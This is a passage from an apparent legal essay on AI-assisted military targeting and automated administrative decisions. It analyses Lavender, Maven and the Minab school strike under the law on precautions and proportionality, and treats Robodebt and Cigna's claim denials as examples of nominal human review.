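The most detailed public account of such a system is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on unnamed intelligence officers. It describes Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. According to Abraham, Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from traits of known members, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant. Its list of suspected militants reached as many as 37,000 names. The army checked a sample of a few hundred, found that about 10% were wrong, and then let officers rely on the list.

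An officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man arrived home, where the army would bomb him.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Wolf uses the report as an illustration without assuming it is accurate, which seems right.

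If the reported figures are correct and officers reviewed every name, checking all 37,000 at 20 seconds each took about 206 hours. One person working six hours a day could have finished in five weeks. By the same figures, the army had no right to target a tenth of the people on the list, or 3,700 people.

The 3,700 is a rough estimate of how many people were listed by mistake, not a count of deaths. The error rate comes from a sample of a few hundred, the threshold reportedly changed over time, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. The figure also excludes relatives and neighbours who died when a bomb hit the home of a correctly listed man. The 20-second check probably removed few of the errors, because confirming that a target is male cannot help a man listed by mistake.

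Accuracy claims can mislead when nearly everyone a system rates is innocent, as with software that searches everyone's journeys for suspicious patterns. If Lavender rated everyone in Gaza and a tenth of the people on its list were there by mistake, it would still be right about 99.8% of civilians.

The number of names does not explain the 20 seconds very well. At 15 minutes each, the list would have taken 9,250 hours, which is about a month's work for 50 officers, and a large army at war can find that many. A stronger excuse would be that real verification needs fresh intelligence, such as a drone watching a house for several hours, and that drones are much scarcer than officers. But a shortage of drones would explain only a lack of surveillance, because officers can spend longer than 20 seconds reading a file without one.

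### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Its planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence in one program where staff can also plan strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, says American forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

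Officials presented the speed as an achievement. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with supporting strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools, which he did not name, could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop.

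A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to check each one, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. The reduction in staff is more informative. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. The army lost nothing if the other staff were only copying coordinates between systems, but it lost a check on targets if some of them were noticing mistakes.

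### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports 165 deaths. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a US official and another source supporting this account.

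The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times reports that an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

The missile seems to have hit the building planners aimed at, but they wrongly thought the building still belonged to the base. They made that mistake well before anyone approved the strike, so a slower approval might not have caught it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that officers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

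Reporting has not established that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether either had, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Old maps misled armies long before AI. But in July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency", although the Pentagon's own target-development platform displayed the alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relayed the story, noted calls for the Pentagon to release its findings. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode software that was working as its designers hoped.

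In *Iran*, a statement from March, Human Rights Watch argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The facts reported so far make that hard to dispute. The building had stood in the same place for years. Half an hour of fresh checking for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 100 analysts about five hours. The United States chose the date of the attack, and looking again at satellite photographs would not have warned Iran. A full inquiry might still find a reason why nobody could make the check, but the tempo of the campaign would be a poor one, because planners drew up the list before the campaign started.

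### Somalia before and after Maven

One bad strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous in general. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to find out with figures from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Maven started as a program that recognised people and vehicles in drone video, and the US military introduced it at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published it jointly with Airwars in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers:

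| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4 times. Deaths per strike also rose, by about a third. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the extra strikes would still have raised minimum deaths from 25 to about 60.

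The study does not claim, and cannot show, that Maven caused any of this. The US military keeps secret which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved it. Looser rules for strikes may also explain the change. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. That removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-level commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. The looser rule was in force for about nine months of the "before" period, so its timing does not closely match the change in the figures, but its effects probably took time to appear.

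A better design would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same place and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon could do that. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that the published record from Somalia contains no sign of the greater precision that advocates say AI brings to targeting. Manson reports that early versions of Maven detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain, though she gives no figure for Somalia. Today's systems are presumably much better.

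### When checking becomes expensive

Weighing the military disadvantages of a precaution creates a problem that the drafters of Additional Protocol I had little reason to notice in 1977. Suppose 20 analysts each work ten hours a day and need ten hours to prepare one target, so they produce 20 targets a day. Software then does most of the preparation, and the analysts need only ten minutes per target and produce 1,200 a day. Someone proposes an extra check that takes ten minutes per target and prevents one mistaken attack in every hundred.

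Before the software, a ten-minute check added a sixtieth to the work on one target, so the army gave up one target for every 60 it checked. Now the check takes as long as preparing a new target, so adding it would cut the day's total from 1,200 to 600. Each check would protect civilians as well as before, but the army would give up 60 times as many targets to do it. A commander who weighs military loss against civilian protection in good faith could conclude, without breaking the rule, that the same rule made a check compulsory last year and makes it optional now.

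Hand's formula worked for the office with 40 reviewers because an hour of review cost the same however many cases came in. The commander measures the burden of using an analyst's time by the number of targets the analyst could have produced in it, and that number rises as the software improves.

But checking forces the army to produce fewer targets only if it can't get more analysts. With 20 more, it could keep producing 1,200 targets a day and check them all. That would cost 20 salaries, which an army that has just cut a team from 2,000 people to 20 could afford many times over. Training analysts takes months, so a force that comes under surprise attack may have to make do with those it has. A force that plans its own campaign can hire and train them beforehand, so whether a check is feasible should depend partly on how the army staffed its operation. The extra ten minutes may also prevent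 more mistakes when officers have spent only ten minutes on a target than when they have spent ten hours, which would offset some of the larger drop in the number of targets.

Human Rights Watch takes a stricter view. It accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, but argues that a party to a conflict that chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to verify. Similarly, in ordinary negligence law, a driver who was speeding can't defend himself by saying he had no time to brake.

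Wolf's reading supports this only in part. The accepted definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time, which include a campaign's tempo once it is under way. But an army must also take precautions when it chooses a method, so it has to justify a fast method against slower ones before adopting it. Speed counts as a military benefit in that comparison, and if the benefit is large enough, the army may lawfully choose the fast method even though it makes somewhat more mistakes. The army should not count that benefit twice, by adopting a method because it is fast and later citing haste as a separate reason to skip checks.

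The rule that Human Rights Watch proposes is stricter than this, and many armies would reject it. Some of the time pressure also comes from the enemy. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and it is dangerous to be slow against an enemy with fast software of its own. The case for the proposal is strongest for fixed targets such as the building in Minab, where the only time pressure was the attacker's own choice. Much of an air campaign is against fixed targets, so applying the rule to them alone would still be a considerable limit.

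The danger is that military practice settles how much checking is practicable before lawyers do. Customary law depends on what states do and what they accept as law. If several armies treat a few seconds of checking as all that is practicable, and others do not object, that may become the ordinary meaning of "practicable". *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, includes a warning that AI can generate targets faster than people can accurately validate them. A government could cite the same fact as a reason to expect less validation.

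### The same law and better information

The Israeli army says that the law has not changed and that its officers verify targets as they would without AI. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, takes a similar view of the software. Wolf quotes him as saying that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. People who hold this view also say that better information makes more precautions feasible, which automatically makes the duty to take them stricter.

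This is a serious argument. A program could compare every building on a target list with last week's satellite photographs and search for a school's website at the same address. In 2003 that would have taken so much work that an army could reasonably have called it impracticable. Now it would take very little, so skipping it is much harder to defend. Wolf also sees no reason why software must make more mistakes than people, and most of the precautions he adds, such as measuring error rates and raising thresholds, take no time from the officer who approves a strike. In the example above, a program that made the extra check in a second would remove the conflict between speed and care.

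The claim that officers verify targets in the same way is weaker. If an army produces ten times as many targets and verifies them as before, it must spend ten times as many hours on verification, by people or by machines that do the work equally well. That is possible, and an army could support the claim by publishing the hours it spends per target and the share of proposals its officers reject. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest either excellent software or inattentive officers, and a test with deliberately wrong proposals could show which. Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, and publishing such figures would be the way to show that.

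### Who has to test the software?

Nobody can weigh the benefits of a precaution without knowing how often the system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring that error rate as the first possible precaution. Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that an attacker who can't foresee how a system will behave lacks the information the law assumes they have. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until stronger safeguards are in place.

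Article 36 of the Protocol already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This clearly covers a missile, but a program that only ranks names is a harder case. The better argument is that it is covered too, because "method" includes the way an army fights, and software that proposes particular people and places for attack shapes that far more directly than a map does. Wolf himself describes classifying targets by combined signs as a method of warfare, and the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2020 that reviews should extend to some decision-support systems. One could object that such a program only informs people, like a map or a telephone, and that lawyers would never finish if they had to review every tool an officer consults. A sensible line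 would include any program whose output goes to somebody as a proposed target, and leave out those that only store or display information.

Even on the wide reading, Article 36 would do less than its supporters hope. It binds only members of the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether it is also customary law. The United States has reviewed its weapons for decades under its own policy, but it can decide which software counts as a weapon. Reviews are usually secret. A targeting program would pass easily, because there are nearly always some circumstances in which an army could use it lawfully, such as against warships at sea. And software changes after its review. Lowering Lavender's threshold by a few points would have added thousands of names without altering a line of code. Unlike European trading rules, the text of Article 36 doesn't require new tests after any material change to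 an algorithm, though a state could adopt that requirement.

### Performing the duty and proving a breach

The wording of Article 57 easily covers these systems, and the doubt about wording concerns only Article 36. "Everything feasible" applies to checking a database as much as to looking through binoculars, and those who "plan or decide" include the staff who set a threshold months before a strike.

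Whether anyone can carry out the duty to check a target depends on the target. An army can check a building it has had on file for years if it has the staff and chooses to use them, but with a lorry that may be carrying a rocket, it may have time only to trust the targeting system or let the lorry go. The duty also extends beyond individual targets. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. An army can still meet that part of the existing law as the number of targets grows, because it can test a database once for all the attacks that rely on it.

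The duty to take precautions exists to protect civilians, but an army that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still make more in total if it attacks far more often, as the office did with its decisions. Article 57 governs how carefully an army attacks but does not limit how often. Shavell found the same gap in the law of negligence.

Finding a breach is harder here than in trading or copyright, because the army holds nearly all the evidence. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat, who said they were driving home from an olive press. Shabibi's account of the strike draws on Manson's 2026 book, which revealed Maven's role. Detecting a vehicle does not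 show who is in it, which raises the question of what else the commander knew. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Even when the facts come out, nobody may be criminally responsible. During the 1999 campaign, NATO aircraft destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The committee that reviewed the campaign thought it wrong to blame the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, and inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders, who had been given wrong information by another agency. That was probably right, because criminal liability requires knowledge. But the same reasoning would excuse most people in a chain that runs from a programmer through a database to an officer with a few seconds to decide. A state can still owe compensation when none of its officers is guilty,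 but survivors usually have no court where they can claim it.

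## Can proportionality, judged attack by attack, limit a fast campaign?

Even an army that attacks only military targets and takes every feasible precaution will usually kill some civilians who live or work nearby. The rule of proportionality in attack limits those deaths. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans an attack if planners expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks not to launch one that would fail this test, and another clause requires them to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would fail. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack*, conclude that the rule is also customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

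### What counts as one attack

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, gave two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing a field in the area. Most cases are harder, and the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh lives against military gains differently. It suggested asking what a "reasonable military commander" would decide, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases.

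The test applies to what the commander expected, not to what happened. A strike that kills nobody can be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill fifty people for a trivial gain. Deaths that nobody could have foreseen don't count against the commander, so a strike that causes them can be lawful. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders must decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Belgium's declaration refers to information that it was feasible for the commander to obtain, so a commander can't rely on not knowing something that an easy check would have revealed. Both declarations are in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database.

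The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean a single bomb. But at least ten states, including Australia, Germany and Britain, have declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The United States and Israel have taken similar positions.

Gillard (2018) explains in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that a commander should judge strikes as a single attack if the advantage of one depends on the others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little if the neighbouring sites can still shoot down aircraft, so the commander should assess the strikes on all the sites together. Gillard insists that an army that credits a strike with the benefits of a larger operation must also count the civilians it expects that operation to kill. Lawyers generally agree that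 an attack can include more than one strike but is smaller than a whole campaign.

### Ten strikes and a thousand

Suppose an air force plans to destroy ten ammunition stores in different parts of a country and expects each strike to kill two civilians. Each store is worth destroying whatever happens to the others. Suppose also that a reasonable commander would accept up to three civilian deaths per store, although real commanders have no such figure. Each strike passes the proportionality test, and the air force expects to kill 20 civilians in total.

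Then software finds 1,000 stores. Each strike is proportionate for the same reason as before, but total expected deaths rise to 2,000. Because the strikes don't depend on each other, they are 1,000 separate attacks, and proportionality in attack does not require anyone to consider whether 2,000 deaths are too many.

The larger campaign also destroys 100 times as many stores. If deaths and military gains both add up, a limit of three deaths per store means a limit of 3,000 deaths for 1,000 stores. A campaign whose attacks each stay within the limit would then also pass a test on the total.

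In the *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, the ICTY suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area" between clear legality and illegality might together break international law. The committee on NATO's bombing replied that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them. It read the judges as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals. Gillard finds little, if any, support for judging attacks together, and thinks repeated heavy harm should instead raise the question of whether the attacker is taking proper precautions.

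Gillard's position is sound as long as the gains and the harm simply add up, which they may not. As the enemy's forces collapse, destroying another ammunition store may bring so little advantage that a reasonable commander would accept only one death for it. A strike that would kill two is then unlawful, though an identical strike was lawful a week earlier. The advantage can also grow, since destroying the last bridge over a river matters more than destroying the first of ten. In a slow campaign, officers can reconsider each target as the war changes. If they strike 1,000 targets in a day from a list they scored the night before, the later strikes rest on estimates of advantage that the earlier strikes have made obsolete.

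### When power, water and hospitals fail together

Harm can also grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose four electrical substations supply a city, and any two can carry the essential load. Losing one or two causes inconvenience, but losing a third stops the water pumps and leaves the hospitals on generators, which soon run out of fuel. If four teams each assess one substation on the same morning, each assuming that the other three will keep working, all four will expect little harm to civilians.

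In *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on a Red Cross blog, Geairon finds this pattern in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, where the worst effects of attacks on infrastructure came from long disruption of connected services, not from the first explosion. Geairon says commanders must already count such indirect and delayed effects when they can foresee them. The rule is therefore adequate for the third substation if whoever judges that strike knows about the others.

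Energy companies already use models to predict how failures spread through a grid, and Geairon describes how a military version could estimate the length of a power cut and its effect on water and hospitals. A team that updated such a model after every strike would see the danger of hitting the third substation, and could no longer claim that nobody could have known about it.

But the model's errors can be hard to notice. People in a war improvise repairs and use informal routes that appear in no database, and Geairon warns that a model may leave out serious harm because the data on it is missing. An officer who reads "no significant effect" on a screen may not realise that the model had no data on the effect.

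### Rules that apply to a campaign

Several other rules might reach the 2,000 deaths:

| Rule | What officials must consider | Does it reach the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in attack | One attack, or several whose military advantage is linked | Only if the strikes belong together |
| Precautions in attack | Each attack, and the methods for choosing targets | Indirectly, as evidence of poor checking |
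| Constant care | All military operations | Yes, but it sets no limit |
| Proportionality in self-defence | The whole armed response | Yes, in relation to the defensive purpose |

Article 57(1) of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations", a wider term than "attack". A headquarters that takes the duty seriously would keep a running total of civilian deaths, compare it with its planners' estimates and change its methods when the two diverge. But the duty sets no limit on total deaths, so it would be hard to prove that 2,000 deaths breached it if planners had expected them all.

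The law of self-defence governs whether and how far a state may use force against another. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defence*, explains that lawyers assess the effects of a defensive response in total. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that it could not judge one part of a United States operation without considering the scale of the whole. The operation had destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft in response to the mining of a US warship, which was badly damaged but did not sink.

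Most scholars compare the response with what the state needs to do to defend itself, not with the size of the original attack. On that view, 2,000 civilian deaths would almost certainly be disproportionate as a response to one damaged ship, but might be lawful in repelling an invasion that threatened a country's survival. The test therefore allows a much larger campaign when the danger is great. It applies to a government's decision to use force and doesn't help an officer choose between targets. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* notes that people often merge this test with the proportionality test for individual attacks, particularly when operations move fast. That is a serious mistake, because an excessive strike is unlawful even when the state is acting in self-defence, and a campaign of individually lawful strikes can still exceed what self-defence allows.

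Some scholars have proposed another test, "strategic proportionality", which would weigh cumulative civilian harm against a state's clearly defined war aims. It would close the gap directly, but no treaty contains it, and governments would have to state those aims precisely.

### From Vietnam to the casualty cutoff

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a long effort to turn judgements about war into numbers. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) begins its account of that effort in Vietnam, where the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective, people manipulated the data, and the scores failed to reflect conditions on the ground. Critics later called the mistake of disregarding whatever is hard to measure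 the "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary of the time.

The American military also developed ways to estimate the damage a bomb would do to its surroundings, at first mainly to infrastructure and later to civilians. By the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, it had a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" and reference tables of population density. Dorsey points out that such tools often omit secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of damage.

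In 2011 the United States introduced the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. Some cutoffs were zero, and others were reportedly as high as 30. Geoffrey Corn, an American expert on military law, explains that the cutoff was never meant to determine how many deaths the law allows. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018, calling it ineffective.

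A cutoff for expected civilian deaths is a sensible way to decide who must approve a strike, but it becomes dangerous when officers treat it as permission for any strike below it. The law requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack. If the cutoff is 20, a strike on a junior fighter that would kill 15 civilians is below it, yet may be plainly excessive. A strike on a missile that is about to hit a crowded city might be lawful even if it would kill 25. One officer whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for the report on Lavender said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would be killed. The Israeli army disputes the report's account of how it chose targets.

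A cutoff for each strike doesn't limit the total expected deaths in a campaign. With a cutoff of 20 expected deaths per strike, officers could approve 1,000 strikes with 20,000 expected deaths in total without consulting anyone senior.

Software that scores every strike makes it easier for a cutoff to replace judgement. It can show the expected number of deaths beside a rating of the target's importance. An officer can compare a number with a limit in a second, but weighing lives against a military gain takes longer, and a commander who receives hundreds of proposals will be tempted to stop at the comparison. Dorsey adds that people's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see. If the screen predicts two deaths and a drone then shows a family arriving, the officer may raise the estimate too little. This is plausible, but Dorsey relies on argument and on research in other fields,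 not on experiments with commanders judging proportionality.

### The case for more numbers

Some scholars take the opposite view. Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, argues that AI will make vague parts of targeting law, including proportionality, more objective. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, explain why AI and proportionality fit together so easily. Proportionality already takes the form of a comparison between costs and benefits, which invites people to collect data and calculate. In 2022 a group of researchers proposed a computational model of the weighing itself, according to the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022).

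A proportionality judgment involves both a forecast and a weighing. How many people will be in a building at noon, and how likely a bomb is to destroy the bunker beneath it, are questions of fact. If one officer estimates one death from a strike and another estimates six, at least one of them is wrong, and software that has learned from thousands of past strikes might be more accurate than either. An army can test its forecasts afterwards and correct them. Vestner is probably right about this part, and better forecasts would stop some strikes that commanders now approve because they underestimate the harm.

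Whether six deaths are too many for an attack on a bunker is a different kind of question, which no amount of strike data can settle. Software could learn what commanders have accepted before, but if they accepted too many deaths, it would consistently repeat their mistake. Roscini has a similar doubt about self-defence. He thinks necessity and proportionality depend so much on context that they would be very difficult to turn into code.

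Numerical limits still have the advantage that others can challenge them. If a general sets a written limit of 20 civilian deaths for an attack on a junior fighter, a lawyer, a minister or a court can dispute it. A general who relies on instinct may apply the same limit without anyone, even the general, being aware of it.

### The same campaign without the software

Defenders of the existing rule also point out that the law judged proportionality attack by attack long before AI, and that huge air campaigns are older still. The ICTY committee thought that the fire bombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo would be unlawful under the Protocol. In 1999 NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, roughly one for every 21 sorties. Around two-thirds of those deaths happened in twelve incidents, so most of the harm did not come from hundreds of small losses that each seemed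 acceptable. Judging one attack at a time could therefore at least cover most of the harm, although the committee found no incident that it thought the prosecutor should investigate.

If 2,000 staff officers prepared the same 1,000 strikes at the same pace without AI, the expected deaths would still be 2,000, and the strikes would still be separate attacks. Estimates of military advantage would go out of date just as quickly, and the teams assessing the substations could make the same mistake. These problems come from the campaign's scale and speed, whether people or AI pick the targets.

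AI makes such campaigns cheaper, so more armies can run them. It also changes how mistakes combine. If 2,000 officers each misjudge the number of people in a building, some will guess too high and others too low, and their errors will partly cancel out. If they all rely on one model that overlooks people sheltering in basements, every estimate will be too low, and the total will be wrong by thousands rather than a few dozen. Older estimation tools also had this weakness to some extent because many officers shared them, but those officers had more time to notice that something was missing.

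### What the estimates could prove

The rule's existing wording covers strikes proposed by software. Such a strike is an "attack" like any other, and "expected" harm includes harm that a model predicted. Because the rule applies to each "attack", the test leaves out the campaign's total harm, as it did before anyone used AI.

With enough people, an army can still judge proportionality at this pace, just as it can still check targets. A hundred commanders could spend an hour on each of the thousand strikes in a ten-hour day. Software can prepare the forecasts, which would leave most of that hour for the commander's judgment. An army that leaves the decision to a cutoff is therefore choosing to save commanders' time.

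Proportionality protects people near a target from a strike expected to harm them excessively compared with its military advantage. It protects them about as well at 1,000 strikes as at ten, provided that officers update their estimates between strikes. It does much less for people who live through the whole campaign, with the power off and the hospital closed. Their protection depends on commanders adding up the effects of different strikes, which the duty of constant care arguably requires, and on governments stopping once they have done enough to defend themselves.

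Proving that an attack was disproportionate has always been difficult because the judgment depends on what the commander expected. The Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for war crimes by requiring that the harm was "clearly excessive" and that the accused knew it would be. Software can at least record the estimate before the strike, and Geairon thinks later review depends on such records of how people interpreted and weighed the information.

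Scale can even make one kind of fault easier to prove. If planners expected 20 deaths from ten strikes and 26 people died, the extra six deaths could easily have been bad luck. If they expected 2,000 from a thousand strikes and 2,600 died, their estimates were almost certainly too low. A commander who knew this and kept using them could no longer claim to expect two deaths per strike. Someone outside the army would need both the expected and the actual death counts to show that the estimates were too low.

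## Is a human decision-maker enough to keep the duty intact?

American commanders answered worries about fast targeting by promising that humans would always make the final decision. Governments, banks and insurers give similar assurances about software that handles benefits, loans and medical bills, and legislators often write them into law. This remedy is attractive because it seems to leave the old duty unchanged. If a statute told an official to decide, an official still decides, but using better tools.

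Part of a human decision-maker's job is to use judgement. A caseworker can see that a claimant's "unexplained income" was a refund from a landlord, even if the form has no box for refunds. She also carries responsibility, because a court can question her and her employer can dismiss her. Someone who has lost a benefit needs a person who will listen to an explanation and can change the result.

One person does not always combine responsibility for a decision, attention to the case and the power to change the outcome. A doctor who signs a refusal is responsible for it even if she has not read the file, and a call-centre worker may listen patiently without being able to change anything. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a machine but takes the blame when it fails.

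### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the people from the process. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, so the software spread the total evenly across fortnights.

A woman might have earned A$26,000 in half a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she drew benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software would have averaged her earnings over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight and treated her 13 reports as false. If she could not explain the difference, perhaps because she had lost her payslips, she owed the government money, which it could deduct from later benefits or take from her tax refund or bank account.

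Staff used to look into such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records, and dealt with about 20,000 a year. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 a week.

Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt.

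Existing law was enough to condemn Robodebt without a statute on algorithms. The government had no legal basis for a debt that rested only on averaging, and the administrative appeals tribunal ruled this many times. The government continued despite those rulings and its own legal advice. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and the department did not appeal against those it lost, so few other people could learn from them. The University of Sydney (2023) reports that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that "did not or could not" stop it.

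The scheme ended only after a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded, in November 2019. Compensation took much longer:

- In June 2021 the court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million, on top of refunds.
- In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.
- In June 2026 the court approved this second settlement. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people will share it, which comes to roughly A$3,500 each once the company that funded the lawsuit has taken its A$35 million.
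- Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments to people who asked for an individual assessment, 13 years after the scheme began.

An officer with the woman's payslips would have seen the mistake at once, but any officer instructed to accept the average would have approved the debt. The fault lay in the method, so an honest answer about whether averaging was lawful would have protected all 433,000 people. Having a person decide each case would probably have helped, but the scheme's worst failure was that nobody with the power to stop it acted on what the lawyers and the tribunal had said.

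### 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept doctors in its process for denying claims. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test on a bill, the software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of illnesses for which Cigna considered that test necessary. If it was not, a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signed the denial.

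According to Cigna's documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, or about 3,000 every working day. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to approve fifty denials.

Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that the company used to pay these claims when the tests were cheap, because a nurse and then a doctor had to review each denial, which cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the software's list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. The cost of review had therefore protected patients by accident, much as the inconvenience of searching paper files once protected privacy. The software removed that cost, although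 a doctor still signed the denials.

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* disputes this account. Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and applies only after treatment, so it denies nobody care. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that matching codes involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence. The 94% figure is consistent with the 300,000 denials if the software checked about five million claims, since 6% of five million is 300,000.

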